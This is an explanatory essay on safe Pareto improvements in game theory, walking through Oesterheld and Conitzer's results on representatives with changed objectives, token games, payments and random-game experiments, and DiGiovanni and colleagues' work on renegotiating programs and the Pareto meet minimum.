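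Rock-paper-scissors also shows why the two games must have no dominated actions. Suppose two copies of the game each gain a dominated action. In the first copy, the new action is to resign, and pay the opponent $10 if they played rock. In the second, it is the same except that the payment is made if the opponent played paper. The only isomorphism between these games maps rock to paper. But by the first assumption, representatives should play both copies as they play ordinary rock-paper-scissors, so rock should correspond to rock.

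Together, the two assumptions can imply that a change of objective is safe. In the Complicated Temptation Game, the robots also choose between two projects. Under the original objectives, stealing dominates refraining for player 1, and controlling access then dominates leaving it free for player 2, so only the choice of project remains. If player 1 restricts its robot to refraining, leaving access free becomes dominant for player 2, and again only the choice of project remains.

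Player 1's adopted objective uses the utilities player 1 originally had when its robot stole and player 2 controlled access. Player 2's utilities for the choice of project are all 1 higher than before. The two remaining games are therefore isomorphic, and the robots should choose projects as they would have originally. By transitivity and symmetry, this gives a correspondence from the original game to the changed one under which both players are at least as well off at every outcome. Player 1's robot gets the same score as before, so all of player 1's gain is in its original objective.

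### A book of games

Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that the two assumptions can't contradict each other, even in a complicated game, by describing representatives that satisfy both.

Each representative owns a book. Every page describes a game without strictly dominated actions, with the actions numbered, and recommends one action to the owner. No two pages describe isomorphic games, but every game without dominated actions is isomorphic to the game on some page. (The book may need infinitely many pages.) To play a game, the representative:

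1. removes strictly dominated actions until none are left;
2. finds the page with a game isomorphic to what remains;
3. translates the page's recommendation into an action of the game it is playing.

If the translation can be done in several ways, all the representatives use the same fixed procedure to choose one.

These representatives satisfy the first assumption because removing a dominated action beforehand leads to the same page. They satisfy the second because they play isomorphic games from the same page. The advice in the books doesn't have to be good. If both players' books recommend daring in Chicken, the representatives crash in both versions of the game, but each loses 2 in the new version instead of 9.

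The argument proves that the assumptions are consistent, but real representatives may not behave like this. They may not even translate one game into the other in the same way. Suppose two drivers each choose a side of the road and get 1 each if they match and 0 otherwise. In a new game, they each get 1.5 for matching and 0.5 otherwise. The games are isomorphic in two ways, since left can correspond to left or to right. If the drivers use different correspondences and match in the old game, they will choose different sides in the new one, and their payoffs will fall from 1 to 0.5 each.

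In their 2025 paper, Oesterheld and Conitzer replace the second assumption with a weaker one that allows for this. Each player's action in the new game must correspond to its old action under some isomorphism, but different players may use different isomorphisms. Under this weaker assumption, the drivers' new game is no longer a safe improvement. Chicken is unaffected because daring can only correspond to daring.

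### Labels and stakes

Schelling's work on focal points, options that help people coordinate because they stand out, raises a more basic objection to the second assumption. Players often rely on the names of their actions or on the story around the game, and an isomorphism ignores both. The commission that decides whether to demand the desert might be more willing to risk an unarmed clash than a war, even if its contract penalizes both equally.

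Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that such context should count as part of the game's description. The assumption would then apply only if the context could be translated along with the actions. They don't formalise context themselves, and they assume that only the payoffs matter to the decision. Their reply keeps the assumption logically sound but limits where it applies, because a change of objective nearly always changes what the actions mean. The assumption is most plausible for a program that is given only a table of payoffs.

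The size of the stakes may also matter. The new version of Chicken halves every difference between payoffs. This doesn't affect a representative that maximises expected utility, but a person might dare more readily when a crash means losing 2 than when it means losing 9. If both players therefore dare in the new game when one would have swerved in the old one, both end up worse off.

### Comparing any set of games

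The same reasoning applies outside delegation. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) consider a principal who chooses which game other people will play. The principal may care about all the players, one of them, or something else, such as the profit from an auction.

They represent the problem as a binary constraint structure. Each game is a variable whose value is the outcome the players would reach. Each outcome correspondence is a constraint on a pair of variables, ruling out some combinations of values. A game Y is a safe improvement on a game X if the principal likes Y's outcome at least as much as X's in every assignment of outcomes that satisfies all the constraints. This is in effect the dominance principle from decision theory, with each such assignment treated as a possible state of the world.

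They also add a rule that the earlier paper left out. If two correspondences hold between the same pair of games, we can keep only the outcomes that both allow. Even with this rule, combining constraints step by step can miss some of their consequences. Suppose four variables can each take one of three values, and every pair must differ. No assignment works, but any three of the variables can satisfy their constraints, so the rules never detect the contradiction. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that such gaps can't arise from their assumptions about dominance and isomorphism.

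The wider framework can also compare games that aren't isomorphic. Consider these two:

| First game | High | Low |
|---|---|---|
| **High** | 8, 8 | 0, 4 |
| **Low** | 4, 0 | 7, 7 |

| Second game | High | Low |
|---|---|---|
| **High** | 9, 8 | 1, 3 |
| **Low** | 4, 1 | 7, 7 |

Every change from the first game to the second makes High more attractive relative to Low. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore suggest that a player who would choose High in the first game would also choose it in the second, but a player who would choose Low in the first might choose either in the second.

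This isn't enough to make the second game safe. Two players who would both have chosen Low might fail to match in the second game, and one of them would get 1 instead of 7. But suppose the players also always reach an equilibrium without randomising. If both would have chosen High, their payoffs go from 8 each to 9 and 8. If both would have chosen Low, they get either 7 each, as before, or 9 and 8. The second game is then a safe Pareto improvement on the first. Oesterheld and Conitzer find the added assumption questionable in games with several equilibria, because two players who aim for different equilibria may reach neither.

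## Building a change of objectives that leaves no player worse off

If representatives ignore strictly dominated actions and play isomorphic games alike, their principals can look for a safe improvement without predicting how the game will go. The search, which follows from the results of Oesterheld and Conitzer, has three steps:

1. Remove strictly dominated actions from the original game until none are left. The representatives would have played the game that survives.
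2. Go back to the full list of actions, including the ones just removed. Match each player's surviving actions with actions from this list, using none twice, so that every surviving outcome is matched with one that is at least as good for every player.
3. Tell the representatives to choose only among the matched actions, and to value each outcome as their principals valued the outcome it replaces.

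Step 3 makes the new game isomorphic to the surviving one, so the representatives should play it the same way. Step 2 ensures that no principal is worse off, whichever outcome the representatives reach.

Any improvement has to use at least one action that step 1 removed, that is, an action no sensible representative would have chosen under its original instructions. If step 1 removes nothing, the matching only rearranges the outcomes of the original game. Player 1's utilities still add up to the same total over all outcomes, so player 1 can't gain at one outcome without losing at another.

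### Sending leaders instead of armies

The two countries that both want a stretch of desert are the players in Oesterheld and Conitzer's Demand Game. The earlier discussion gave the payoffs when both countries are armed. A country without an army can still demand the desert by sending only its leader, and if both do this, no war follows. Oesterheld and Conitzer give these payoffs, with country 1's first:

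| | Army, demand | Army, refrain | No army, demand | No army, refrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Army, demand** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Army, refrain** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **No army, demand** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **No army, refrain** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Both armed actions strictly dominate both unarmed ones, so step 1 leaves only the four outcomes in the top left corner. There are 144 ways to match each country's two surviving actions with two of its four original ones. Only two leave both countries at least as well off at every outcome. One changes nothing, and the other replaces each armed action with its unarmed counterpart.

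In step 3, the countries forbid armies and give their representatives the old payoffs:

| | No army, demand | No army, refrain |
|---|---|---|
| **No army, demand** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **No army, refrain** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

By the countries' original objectives, the only difference from the armed game is that a clash is worth 1 to each country instead of −3. If each representative would have demanded the desert a quarter of the time in the armed game, they would have clashed one time in sixteen, so the change raises each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1.

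The representatives have to dislike the harmless clash as much as war, because this artificial dislike preserves the risk that would have made one side give way. Suppose the countries gave up their armies but left their representatives' objectives unchanged. Demanding would then be worth 1 instead of 0 if the other side demanded, and 2 instead of 1 if it refrained. Both representatives would demand, and each country would get 1. This is better than war, but a country whose representative would otherwise have won the whole desert loses 1.

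Each country also needs protection against cheating by the other, so it can submit a program that plays the new game if the other country's program is the same and otherwise sends an army to demand the desert. A country that submits a different program then gets at most 0. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove more generally that such programs can support any safe improvement in equilibrium, as long as the original game would have given each player at least its threat point on average. As in Tennenholtz's folk theorem, the programs limit a deviating player to its threat point.

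The change is safe only if the desert is worth at least as much to a country that wins it without an army as to one that wins it with an army. If keeping an army is expensive, the unarmed outcomes are even better and the change remains safe. But if an unarmed winner could hold only part of the desert and got 1.5 instead of 2, the change would no longer be safe.

The method can also fail simply because a player has too few actions to match. Suppose country 1 has a second way to invade, with the same payoffs as the first against an armed opponent and slightly different ones against an unarmed opponent. Three of its actions now survive step 1, but it has only two unarmed actions to match them with. The countries could further assume that one of two equivalent actions doesn't matter. Alternatively, *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* lets principals list the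 same action twice under different names, so that each way of invading has its own unarmed counterpart.

### When one player commits alone

In the Demand Game, both countries have to change their instructions. In the Complicated Temptation Game, where the robots also choose between two projects, a change by player 1 alone is enough. The payoffs below come from a 2021 manuscript by Oesterheld and Conitzer, with the projects renumbered to match the published version. T stands for stealing, R for refraining, C for tight control and F for free access. The number after each letter indicates the project.

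| | C1 | C2 | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **T1** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 | 6, 0 | 6, 0 |
| **T2** | 1, 1 | 2, 4 | 6, 0 | 6, 0 |
| **R1** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 5, 3 | 2, 2 |
| **R2** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 3, 2 | 3, 5 |

As explained earlier, only stealing and tight control survive step 1, which leaves the top left corner. Player 1 matches stealing with refraining on the same project, which leads player 2 to replace control with free access:

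| Original outcome | Original payoffs | New outcome | New payoffs | Value to player 1's robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1, C1 | 4, 2 | R1, F1 | 5, 3 | 4 |
| T1, C2 | 1, 1 | R1, F2 | 2, 2 | 1 |
| T2, C1 | 1, 1 | R2, F1 | 3, 2 | 1 |
| T2, C2 | 2, 4 | R2, F2 | 3, 5 | 2 |

Player 2 needs no new instructions. It will choose free access once player 1's robot can't steal, and its payoffs already have the right pattern because each is exactly 1 higher than before. The difference happens to be constant in this game, but a player who wants to commit alone can't rely on that.

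Player 1's own payoffs don't have the right pattern, so player 1 has to change its robot's objective as well as forbid theft. Under the original objective, refraining on the second project is worth 3 whichever project player 2 chooses, as long as player 2 leaves access free, whereas in the original game choosing the second project risked a payoff of 1. A robot facing these payoffs might choose between the projects differently, and player 2 might worry that the first project had become more likely.

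If both players could commit, a simpler option would be to toss a coin between (R1, F1) and (R2, F2), which would give each of them 4 on average. None of the original outcomes gives either player more than 4, so neither could object. Changing the objective is useful because only one player has to commit.

A player who can commit alone might seem to have no reason to protect the other player's payoff. Player 1 could commit its robot to refrain and work on the first project. If player 2 chose its best response, player 1 would get 5, the most it can get by committing to a fixed action. With the safe change, player 1 gets only 3 if the robots settle on the second project.

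But this commitment leaves player 2 with 3, and it would have got 4 if the robots had settled on the second project in the original game. It might retaliate by controlling access anyway, which would lower its own payoff by 3 and player 1's by 5. Oesterheld and Conitzer give several reasons to expect retaliation. Player 2 may be unable to write subtle instructions but still able to commit to punishing anyone whose commitments clearly leave it worse off. Many people behave as if they had made such a commitment, because unfair treatment makes them angry. Player 2 may also want later opponents to know that it resists coercion. But it would benefit from a reputation for accepting safe improvements, since others would then offer them.

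### How hard the search is

In theory, the principals can try every possible matching. If two players have ten actions each, there are 518,400 matchings to check when three actions survive for each player, and about 3.3 trillion when eight do.

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that deciding whether a game has a safe improvement of this kind is NP-complete, even with two players and even if only one may change its instructions. A computer can quickly check a proposed matching, but no known method finds one quickly in every game.

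Their proof starts from a problem about graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. The subgraph isomorphism problem is to decide whether a large graph contains a copy of a small one. For example, a square with one diagonal contains a triangle, but a plain square doesn't. We can write a graph as a payoff table with a row and a column for each point, putting a 1 where a line joins two points and a 0 elsewhere.

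Let the small graph's table be the game that survives step 1, and let the large graph's table describe the actions available in step 2. A matching that lowers no payoff has to put every 1 in the small table on a 1 in the large table, which amounts to placing every line of the small graph on a line of the large one. A quick way to find safe improvements would therefore be a quick way to solve the graph problem, which is itself NP-complete. (A full proof also has to make the two players place the points in the same way, since one of them chooses rows and the other columns.)

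The theorem is about the worst case. The search is quick when few actions survive, and the experiments described below used a standard search method on games with up to nine actions per player.

### Commitments that others can check afterwards

The other players can rely on a change of objective only if they can see what a representative is trying to achieve. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* notes that this seems infeasible when people with a stake in the outcome make the decision in their own minds. It studies three alternatives that an observer can check by watching the players' actions.

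The first is disarmament, a promise not to take certain actions. This is enough in the original robot game, where player 1 only has to renounce theft, but not in the Demand Game, where countries that gave up their armies and kept their own objectives would both demand the desert. Deciding whether a safe disarmament exists is NP-complete. Even checking a proposed one is as hard as deciding whether two graphs are the same apart from the names of their points, because the players keep their utilities and the check must determine whether the remaining game matches the old one.

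The second alternative is a token game, as in the improved version of Chicken. The players choose words that are only labels, having agreed beforehand what each pair of words leads to. They can write the words on paper and reveal them at the same time. The paper's example is a dispute over a seaway that melting sea ice has made navigable. Each country claims either the disputed part or the whole seaway, by sending its navy or by making an announcement. International outrage makes claiming the whole seaway a dominated choice, which leaves only claims to the disputed part.

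If each country expects to send its navy while the other only makes an announcement, each expects 5. No single agreement can satisfy both, because their payoffs never add up to more than 7. But they reach 7 at an outcome that uses dominated actions, where both claim the whole seaway and only one sends its navy. That country gets 8 and the other gets −1. The countries can use this outcome to build a token game in which each original payoff v becomes 0.6v + 2:

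| Words chosen | Original payoffs | New payoffs | What the countries then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both "announce" | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 | Announce claims to the disputed part (20%), or give either country the 8 (40% each) |
| "Navy" against "announce" | 5, 0 | 5, 2 | Give the 8 to the country that wrote "navy" (two thirds) or to the other (one third) |
| Both "navy" | −10, −10 | −4, −4 | Announce claims to the disputed part (half), or both send navies there (half) |

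(The paper prints −5.5 for the last case, but the formula and the isomorphism require −4.) The countries can make the random choices in public, so each can check that the other has kept its promise. They can also choose the words themselves, without representatives.

When words can stand for random choices like these, a computer can quickly decide whether a safe token game exists. If each pair of words must stand for a single outcome, the problem is still manageable for a fixed number of players, but it becomes NP-complete when the game is written compactly, for instance by listing only the nonzero payoffs.

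The third alternative is for players who can credibly reveal what they would have done and promise to act on that information. The two countries could agree that if both would have sent armies to demand the desert, both will refrain, and that otherwise they will do what they would have done anyway. If all the players can make such promises together, a safe improvement exists whenever some surviving outcome is inefficient. If only one player can make them, finding a safe improvement is NP-hard. The difficulty is ensuring that players reveal the truth, since a country that could choose what to reveal would say it had been about to demand the desert.

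Oesterheld and Conitzer had earlier shown that representatives can get the same results with tokens if their principals also give them artificial objectives over the tokens. They warn that the extra coordination may change what the outcomes are worth. In the usual story behind Chicken, for example, the winner earns admiration for accepting a grave risk, and a driver who had arranged beforehand to prevent the crash would not earn it.

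### Adding payments

Token games can do more if the players can pay each other. In the earlier example, Chicken with an extra action, Concede, for player 2, *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* replaces each payoff v with 0.5v + 2.5. We can derive both numbers.

When player 2 concedes, player 1 gets 8 and player 2 gets 0, so the players can share a total of 8. Each original outcome without a crash is worth only 6 in total. Suppose each player's new payoff is mv + b, where v is the player's original payoff, and the new payoffs add up to 8 whenever the players avoid a crash. Then b must be 4 − 3m, and a player who dares successfully gets 4 + 2m. The change is safe only if this is at least the original 5, so m must be at least 0.5.

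| | Dares successfully | Swerves alone | Both swerve | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original game** | 5 | 1 | 3 | −9 |
| **m = 1, b = 1** | 6 | 2 | 4 | −8 |
| **m = 0.5, b = 2.5** | 5 | 3 | 4 | −2 |

Setting m = 0.5 makes the loss from a crash as small as it can be without leaving a successful darer worse off. To get −2 each, the players both dare with probability 5/12 and both swerve otherwise. In the other cases, player 2 concedes and player 1 gives it 3, 4 or 5 of the 8, depending on the tokens.

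The harm from a crash can't disappear completely, because the players choose their tokens by their own objectives. If a crash did no harm, both players would dare. Originally, daring gained a player 2 if the other swerved and lost it 10 if the other dared. In the new game it gains 1 or loses 5, so the ratio of gain to loss is the same. The countries in the Demand Game could remove all the harm of war because only their representatives had to dislike the clash.

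Neither method is always better. In the Demand Game, token games don't help, with or without payments. The outcomes with payoffs (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) already reach the highest possible total, so no safe change can raise either country's payoff at any of them. These payoffs must therefore stay the same, and a formula mv + b that leaves 0, 1 and 2 unchanged leaves every number unchanged, including −3.

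In Chicken with Concede, new objectives don't help without payments. No replacement is as good for player 2 as daring while player 1 swerves, and conceding is worse for player 2 than swerving. Adding payments lets the players avoid the crash entirely. Player 2's representative would concede instead of daring, but both representatives would value the outcomes as if player 2's representative had dared. Player 1 would then pay 4 to player 2 if player 1's representative dared, which would otherwise have led to a crash, and 6 if it swerved.

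Payments can help even if no action is dominated. Suppose neither player can concede, and successful daring is worth 6 to player 1 but 5 to player 2. The players can change each of player 1's payoffs from v to 0.8v + 1.2, which leaves the 6 unchanged and raises the rest, while player 2's payoffs stay the same. This change is safe, but player 2 gains nothing from agreeing to it.

### Burning money and selling bets

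The same paper finds that players can sometimes gain by promising to destroy some of their own wealth. In Chicken with Concede, token games without payments can't help, but token games with such promises can raise player 2's payoffs from v to 0.75v + 1.25 while leaving player 1's unchanged. If both players choose "dare" in the token game, they both swerve in the real one and get 3 each. Player 1 then destroys 12, which leaves it with the −9 it would have got from the crash, so its incentives to dare or swerve stay the same. Player 2 destroys 8.5 and ends up with −5.5.

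In two-player games where ordinary token games fail, promises to burn money can never make both players strictly better off. Such promises also provide no additional benefit if the players can pay each other.

The players can sell a third party a claim to wealth they would otherwise destroy. In ordinary Chicken, without Concede, every outcome except the crash is worth 6 in total, so payments between the players can't help. But the players can promise never to crash and, if both choose the "dare" token, to pay 24 to whoever holds a certificate. That payment would leave them with −18 in total, the same as a real crash. They sell the certificate to the third party before play and split the price.

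A buyer who expects each player to dare one time in six should pay up to 24/36, or about 0.67. Each player then gains 0.33 whatever happens. This works like insurance in reverse, since the players receive a fixed sum first and pay out when things go badly. Only the buyer needs to estimate the probability of a double "dare".

The sale must not affect how the players choose their tokens. The buyer would profit from a double "dare", so it must have no way to influence the players. The players must not make other commitments before the sale, because they could raise the price by making a double "dare" more likely. The price must also stay secret until after play, because each player could infer something from it about what the buyer expects. If no buyer will estimate the probability of a double "dare", two pairs of players in separate games can exchange certificates instead.

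Under these conditions, the approach works in nearly every game. It fails only if all the surviving outcomes have the same total payoff and no removed outcome has a higher total. It would even work in the Demand Game, where the certificate would pay 8 after a double demand.

### How often random games allow an improvement

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* compares these methods on 350,000 random two-player games, 50,000 for each number of actions per player from three to nine. Every payoff was drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The table gives the percentage of games in which each method allows a safe improvement, and the percentage in which both players can strictly gain.

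| Method | Any safe improvement | Both players can gain |
|---|---|---|
| **Agreeing on one outcome or lottery** | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| **The same, with payments** | 10.1% | 10.1% |
| **Changing the representatives' objectives** | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| **The same, with duplicate actions** | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| **The same, with payments** | 12.1% | 12.1% |
| **Token games** | 9.0% | 8.0% |
| **Token games with money burning** | 10.6% | 8.0% |
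| **Token games with payments** | 46.3% | 13.3% |

If both players have to gain, token games with payments are only slightly ahead of changes of objectives with payments. Much of their apparent lead comes from the 33% of games in which they can strictly benefit only one player, as in the example where only player 1 gained. Averaged over all the games, the best token game with payments adds 0.151 to the players' total utility, and the best change of objectives without payments adds 0.042. But token games with payments add less in each game they improve. Dividing each average by how often the method works gives about 0.33 for token games with payments and 0.65 for changes of objectives without payments.

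The percentages depend on which actions the representatives will certainly avoid. If they also avoid any action that is always worse than some random mixture of other actions, changes of objectives work in 8.5% of the games, or 18.1% with payments. Token games with payments work in 51.6%.

Random games are useful for comparing methods because nobody has picked the examples to suit one of them. Drawing the payoffs from a normal distribution gave similar results. But the percentages aren't estimates of what share of real conflicts allow a safe improvement. They depend partly on the game sizes chosen, since random games with more actions are less likely to have dominated ones.

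Random payoffs also lack the structure that made the Demand Game work. In that game, the unarmed actions were milder versions of the armed ones, with the same winner and prize. In a random game, the payoffs of one set of actions are almost independent of those of another. If they were fully independent, a given matching of four surviving outcomes with four others would have about a 1 in 256 chance of leaving both players better off at every outcome. With nine surviving outcomes, the chance would be about 1 in 262,000.

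Real opponents often have a milder way to settle a dispute, such as going to court instead of fighting, so changes of objectives may work more often in real conflicts than in random games. The results for payments may be too optimistic, because players in the experiment could transfer any amount of utility without loss, and countries or companies in conflict may have no such means of payment. Testing these guesses would require payoff estimates from actual disputes. Oesterheld and Conitzer leave open which real situations already use safe improvements or could benefit from them.

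## Whether the players will accept such a change

A change of objectives that leaves every player at least as well off can still fail if one player doesn't offer it or another turns it down. Oesterheld and Conitzer showed that programs can support any safe improvement in equilibrium if the original game gives each player at least its threat point, but this doesn't mean that the players will adopt one.

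Under their definition, the original game counts as a safe improvement on itself, since nobody does worse. So there is also an equilibrium in which the countries in the Demand Game go on risking war. An equilibrium also assumes that each country knows which program the other will submit. If one guesses wrong and the programs don't match, both send armies to demand the desert and each gets −3, compared with an average of 0.75 in the original game's symmetric equilibrium.

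### Programs that renegotiate

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) studies players who don't know each other's programs but have beliefs about them, which may be wrong. Each player submits the program with the highest expected payoff given the player's beliefs. When every player does this, their programs and beliefs form a subjective equilibrium.

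In their example, two people let AI assistants arrange a meeting. Each assistant names one of three time slots, and the meeting takes place only if they name the same one. Meeting in slot 1 is worth 3 to player 1 and 1 to player 2, while slot 2 is worth 1 to player 1 and 3 to player 2. Slot 3 is worth 1 to each, and both get nothing if they don't meet.

Suppose player 1 thinks there is an 80% chance that player 2's program will insist on slot 2 except against a program that always names slot 1, and a 20% chance that it will always name slot 2. Player 1 then expects an average payoff of 2.4 from submitting "always slot 1", compared with 1 from "always slot 2". If player 2 has the mirror image of these beliefs, it submits "always slot 2". The assistants then name different slots, nobody meets, and both players get 0. Both players responded sensibly to their beliefs, but those beliefs were too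 optimistic.

A renegotiation program adds a second stage to the program that the player would otherwise have submitted, which DiGiovanni and colleagues call its default. It works like this:

1. It checks whether the other program also renegotiates. If not, it runs its default against that program.
2. If the other program does renegotiate, it works out what the two defaults would do against each other.
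3. If that outcome is inefficient, it names a replacement that is at least as good for both players.
4. If the other program names the same replacement, both programs carry it out. Otherwise, both do what their defaults would have done.

In the example, both programs could play slot 3 whenever the defaults would mismatch, giving each player 1 instead of 0. The programs determine what the defaults would do by reading them, so the players don't need to assume that representatives play isomorphic games alike.

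A player who cares only about its own payoff can add this second stage without losing anything, provided that the other program treats a renegotiating program exactly as it would treat that program's default. The player then does at least as well as it would have with its default if the programs name the same replacement, and gets what its default would have got if they don't. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that players are certain this condition holds. They argue that it would be odd to punish somebody for being willing to renegotiate when that willingness hasn't changed how they treat you.

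With this assumption, adding the second stage never lowers a player's expected payoff. If players also choose to renegotiate when they are indifferent, they will all renegotiate, whatever else they believe about each other.

### Disagreeing about which improvement to make

Renegotiation fails if the two programs specify different replacements. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, an essay on the same research, gives the example of two countries that could replace a war over territory with a lottery. Suppose the territory is worth 100, country 1 would win a war 70% of the time, and fighting would cost each country 30. On average, war is worth 40 to country 1 and 0 to country 2. A lottery with the same odds as the war would be worth 70 and 30, and a fair coin toss would be worth 50 each. Both countries prefer either lottery to war, but they fight if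 country 1 will accept only the 70–30 lottery and country 2 only the coin toss.

Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the safe Pareto improvement (SPI) selection problem. They suggest that a player could be "dove-ish" and accept whichever SPI the other player demands, as long as no further safe improvement on it is possible. A dove-ish player has little reason to hold out, because an SPI can't leave that player worse off than the original game would have.

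This works if exactly one player is a dove. If both are, each waits for the other to name an improvement, and if neither is, they may find nothing they both accept. The dove may also gain nothing. In Chicken with Concede, where the players can share a total of 8 whenever they avoid a crash, player 2 could demand a change that adds 2 to each of its own payoffs and leaves player 1's the same. The change is safe, and a dove would accept it.

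How much a dove gives up depends on the kind of change. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* measures this in the same 350,000 random games it uses to count improvements. For each player, it values an improvement by that player's average gain when every surviving outcome is equally likely, and then compares the players' favourites. When the favourites differ, it calculates the concession ratio, the largest share of its best possible gain that a player can get while the other player gets its favourite. It also calculates the share each player would get from the Nash bargaining solution.

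| Method | Same favourite (% of all games) | Different favourites (% of all games) | Concession ratio | Share at the Nash solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Changing the representatives' objectives** | 6.2% | 0.2% | 46% | 82% |
| **The same, with duplicate actions** | 6.8% | 0.7% | 75% | 92% |
| **The same, with payments** | 4.7% | 7.4% | 7% | 54% |
| **Token games** | 4.9% | 3.2% | 15% | 68% |
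| **Token games with payments** | 4.9% | 8.4% | 9% | 62% |

With changes of objectives alone, the players disagree in only about 3% of the games where an improvement exists. Token games with payments find an improvement most often, but they also lead to the most disagreement, with the players disagreeing in 63% of the games where both can gain. Payments let the players divide a gain in any proportion, which gives them something to bargain over.

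To estimate roughly how much this could matter, suppose each player either insists on its favourite or is willing to accept the other's. If both are willing, they toss a coin to decide whose favourite to use, and if both insist, they get no improvement. At the average concession ratios, each player in the symmetric equilibrium would insist 37% of the time with changes of objectives and 84% of the time with token games and payments. When their favourites differ, they would miss the improvement 14% of the time in the first case and 71% in the second. Unless their programs punish a mismatch, as those in the Demand Game do, they would then play the original game and be no worse off than if they had never negotiated.

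These figures assume that each player knows what every improvement is worth to the other. In practice, an improvement's value to a player depends on how that player expects the original game to go, and players may misrepresent their expectations to get a better deal.

### A fallback worth no more than giving in

DiGiovanni and colleagues solve part of the selection problem by having each program list many replacements it would accept. If the lists overlap, a rule fixed in advance picks an outcome from the overlap. The rule never picks an outcome if another one in the overlap would be better for one player and no worse for the other. The players must use the same rule, but a player who dislikes it can adjust its list to compensate, so they have little reason to fight over which rule to use.

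The essay illustrates the idea with a game called Costly War. Two countries can divide territory worth 100, and if their demands are incompatible, they fight a war in which each loses 50. A country that gives up the territory gets 0.

Suppose country 1 demands 80 and country 2 demands 70. Without a fallback, they fight and get −50 each. Now suppose each country will also accept any outcome that gives the other no more than its own demand would have left over. Country 1 then accepts anything that gives country 2 at most 20, and country 2 accepts anything that gives country 1 at most 30. The best outcome both accept gives 30 to country 1 and 20 to country 2. Half the territory's value is wasted, but each country gets as much as it would have by accepting the other's demand.

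If both countries demand everything, each accepts only outcomes that leave the other with nothing, so the only outcome both accept gives them 0 each. They might achieve this by leaving the territory empty. Each country is still 50 better off than after a war.

This last case illustrates the general guarantee. DiGiovanni and colleagues consider the payoff each player gets in the efficient outcome it likes least. In simple bargaining problems, this is what the player gets by conceding fully to the other side. They call the combination of these payoffs the Pareto meet minimum, a term from the economist Matthew Rabin. Both payoffs are 0 in Costly War and 1 in the meeting example. They prove that, under assumptions like those above, each player is willing to extend its list so that, if both do, neither gets less than its payoff in the Pareto meet minimum.

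In this extension, a player keeps the outcome it would otherwise have reached and adds only outcomes that are at least as good for itself and that raise the other player's payoff no further than the guaranteed level. In Costly War, a country facing a payoff of −50 adds all the outcomes that give it at least 0 and give the other country exactly 0. If both countries do this, both lists include the outcome that gives each country 0.

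The extension also has to depend on the other player's program. Suppose that against some program, country 1 would get 10 and country 2 would get −10. If country 1 always listed the outcome where each country gets 0, the rule might pick that outcome, leaving country 1 with 0 instead of 10. Since country 1 can read the other program, it can limit its additions to outcomes that give it at least 10 and country 2 exactly 0.

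A more generous fallback would avoid more waste, but it would also be easier to exploit. Suppose country 2 is sure that country 1 will accept a demand for 50, but country 2 is considering a demand for 80. The table shows the probability of acceptance above which country 2 gains by demanding 80 instead.

| Country 2's payoff after a clash | Chance of acceptance needed |
|---|---|
| −50 (war) | 77% |
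| 0 (as if it had conceded fully) | 62.5% |
| 50 (an equal division) | Any chance at all |

If country 1 promised to divide the territory equally after every clash, country 2 would risk nothing by demanding more than half. This is why DiGiovanni and colleagues don't expect players to promise more than the minimum. According to the essay, their assumptions also allow beliefs under which players have no incentive to guarantee each other anything better. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a joint procedure with the same guarantee in 2013, but according to the essay he didn't prove that each player would want to take part.

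In some games the guarantee doesn't help the players. In the Demand Game, a country that invades an unarmed neighbour gets 5 and the neighbour gets −5. This outcome is efficient because no other outcome gives the invader as much. The Pareto meet minimum is therefore −5 for each country, worse than the −3 they get from war. The earlier change of objectives does much better in this game, since it raises each country's payoff from a clash to 1.

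The proof also depends on how players break ties. By much the same argument, a country that added only its favourite outcome to its list would also lose nothing, but two countries that did this would still go to war. DiGiovanni and colleagues reply that a player who expects to do equally well with two lists will choose the longer one.

That is a reasonable assumption if players see any chance of needing the fallback. Suppose country 1 thinks there is a 10% chance that the longer list will turn a war into a payoff of 0. The longer list is then worth 5 on average. Country 1 should use it unless it thinks country 2 is at least 50% likely to respond by taking 10 more from it. So country 1 can use the longer list without being certain, as the theorem requires, that nobody will punish it.

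The other assumptions are more demanding. The players must be able to read each other's programs, know each other's payoffs, and commit independently. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports that unpublished work suggests the main argument still holds when one player commits first, but that this needs more careful checking. It also says that the published algorithm needs revising because it offers the fallback unconditionally, which leaves it open to exploitation.

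### Whether a fallback leads to bolder demands

A player who knows that a clash will do little harm may demand more, just as an insured driver may take more risks. This can be a serious problem in the Chicken game from earlier, where the players get 3 each if both swerve and −9 each if they crash. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. The game's Pareto meet minimum is 1 each. Suppose the players know in advance that a fallback will make a crash less harmful, and then decide whether to dare by their original objectives.

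| Payoff from a crash | How often each player dares (symmetric equilibrium) | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| −9 | 17% | 2.67 |
| −4 | 29% | 2.43 |
| 0 | 67% | 1.67 |
| 1 | 100% | 1 |

The players do worse as the crash gets milder. If the fallback gives each player 1, daring is never worse than swerving, so both always dare and get 1.

This is consistent with DiGiovanni and colleagues' theorem, since neither player gets less than 1. For any program a player might submit, the theorem compares versions with and without the fallback. It doesn't compare the programs players choose when a fallback is available with the ones they would choose otherwise. So every player can prefer to add the fallback and still end up worse off because it is available.

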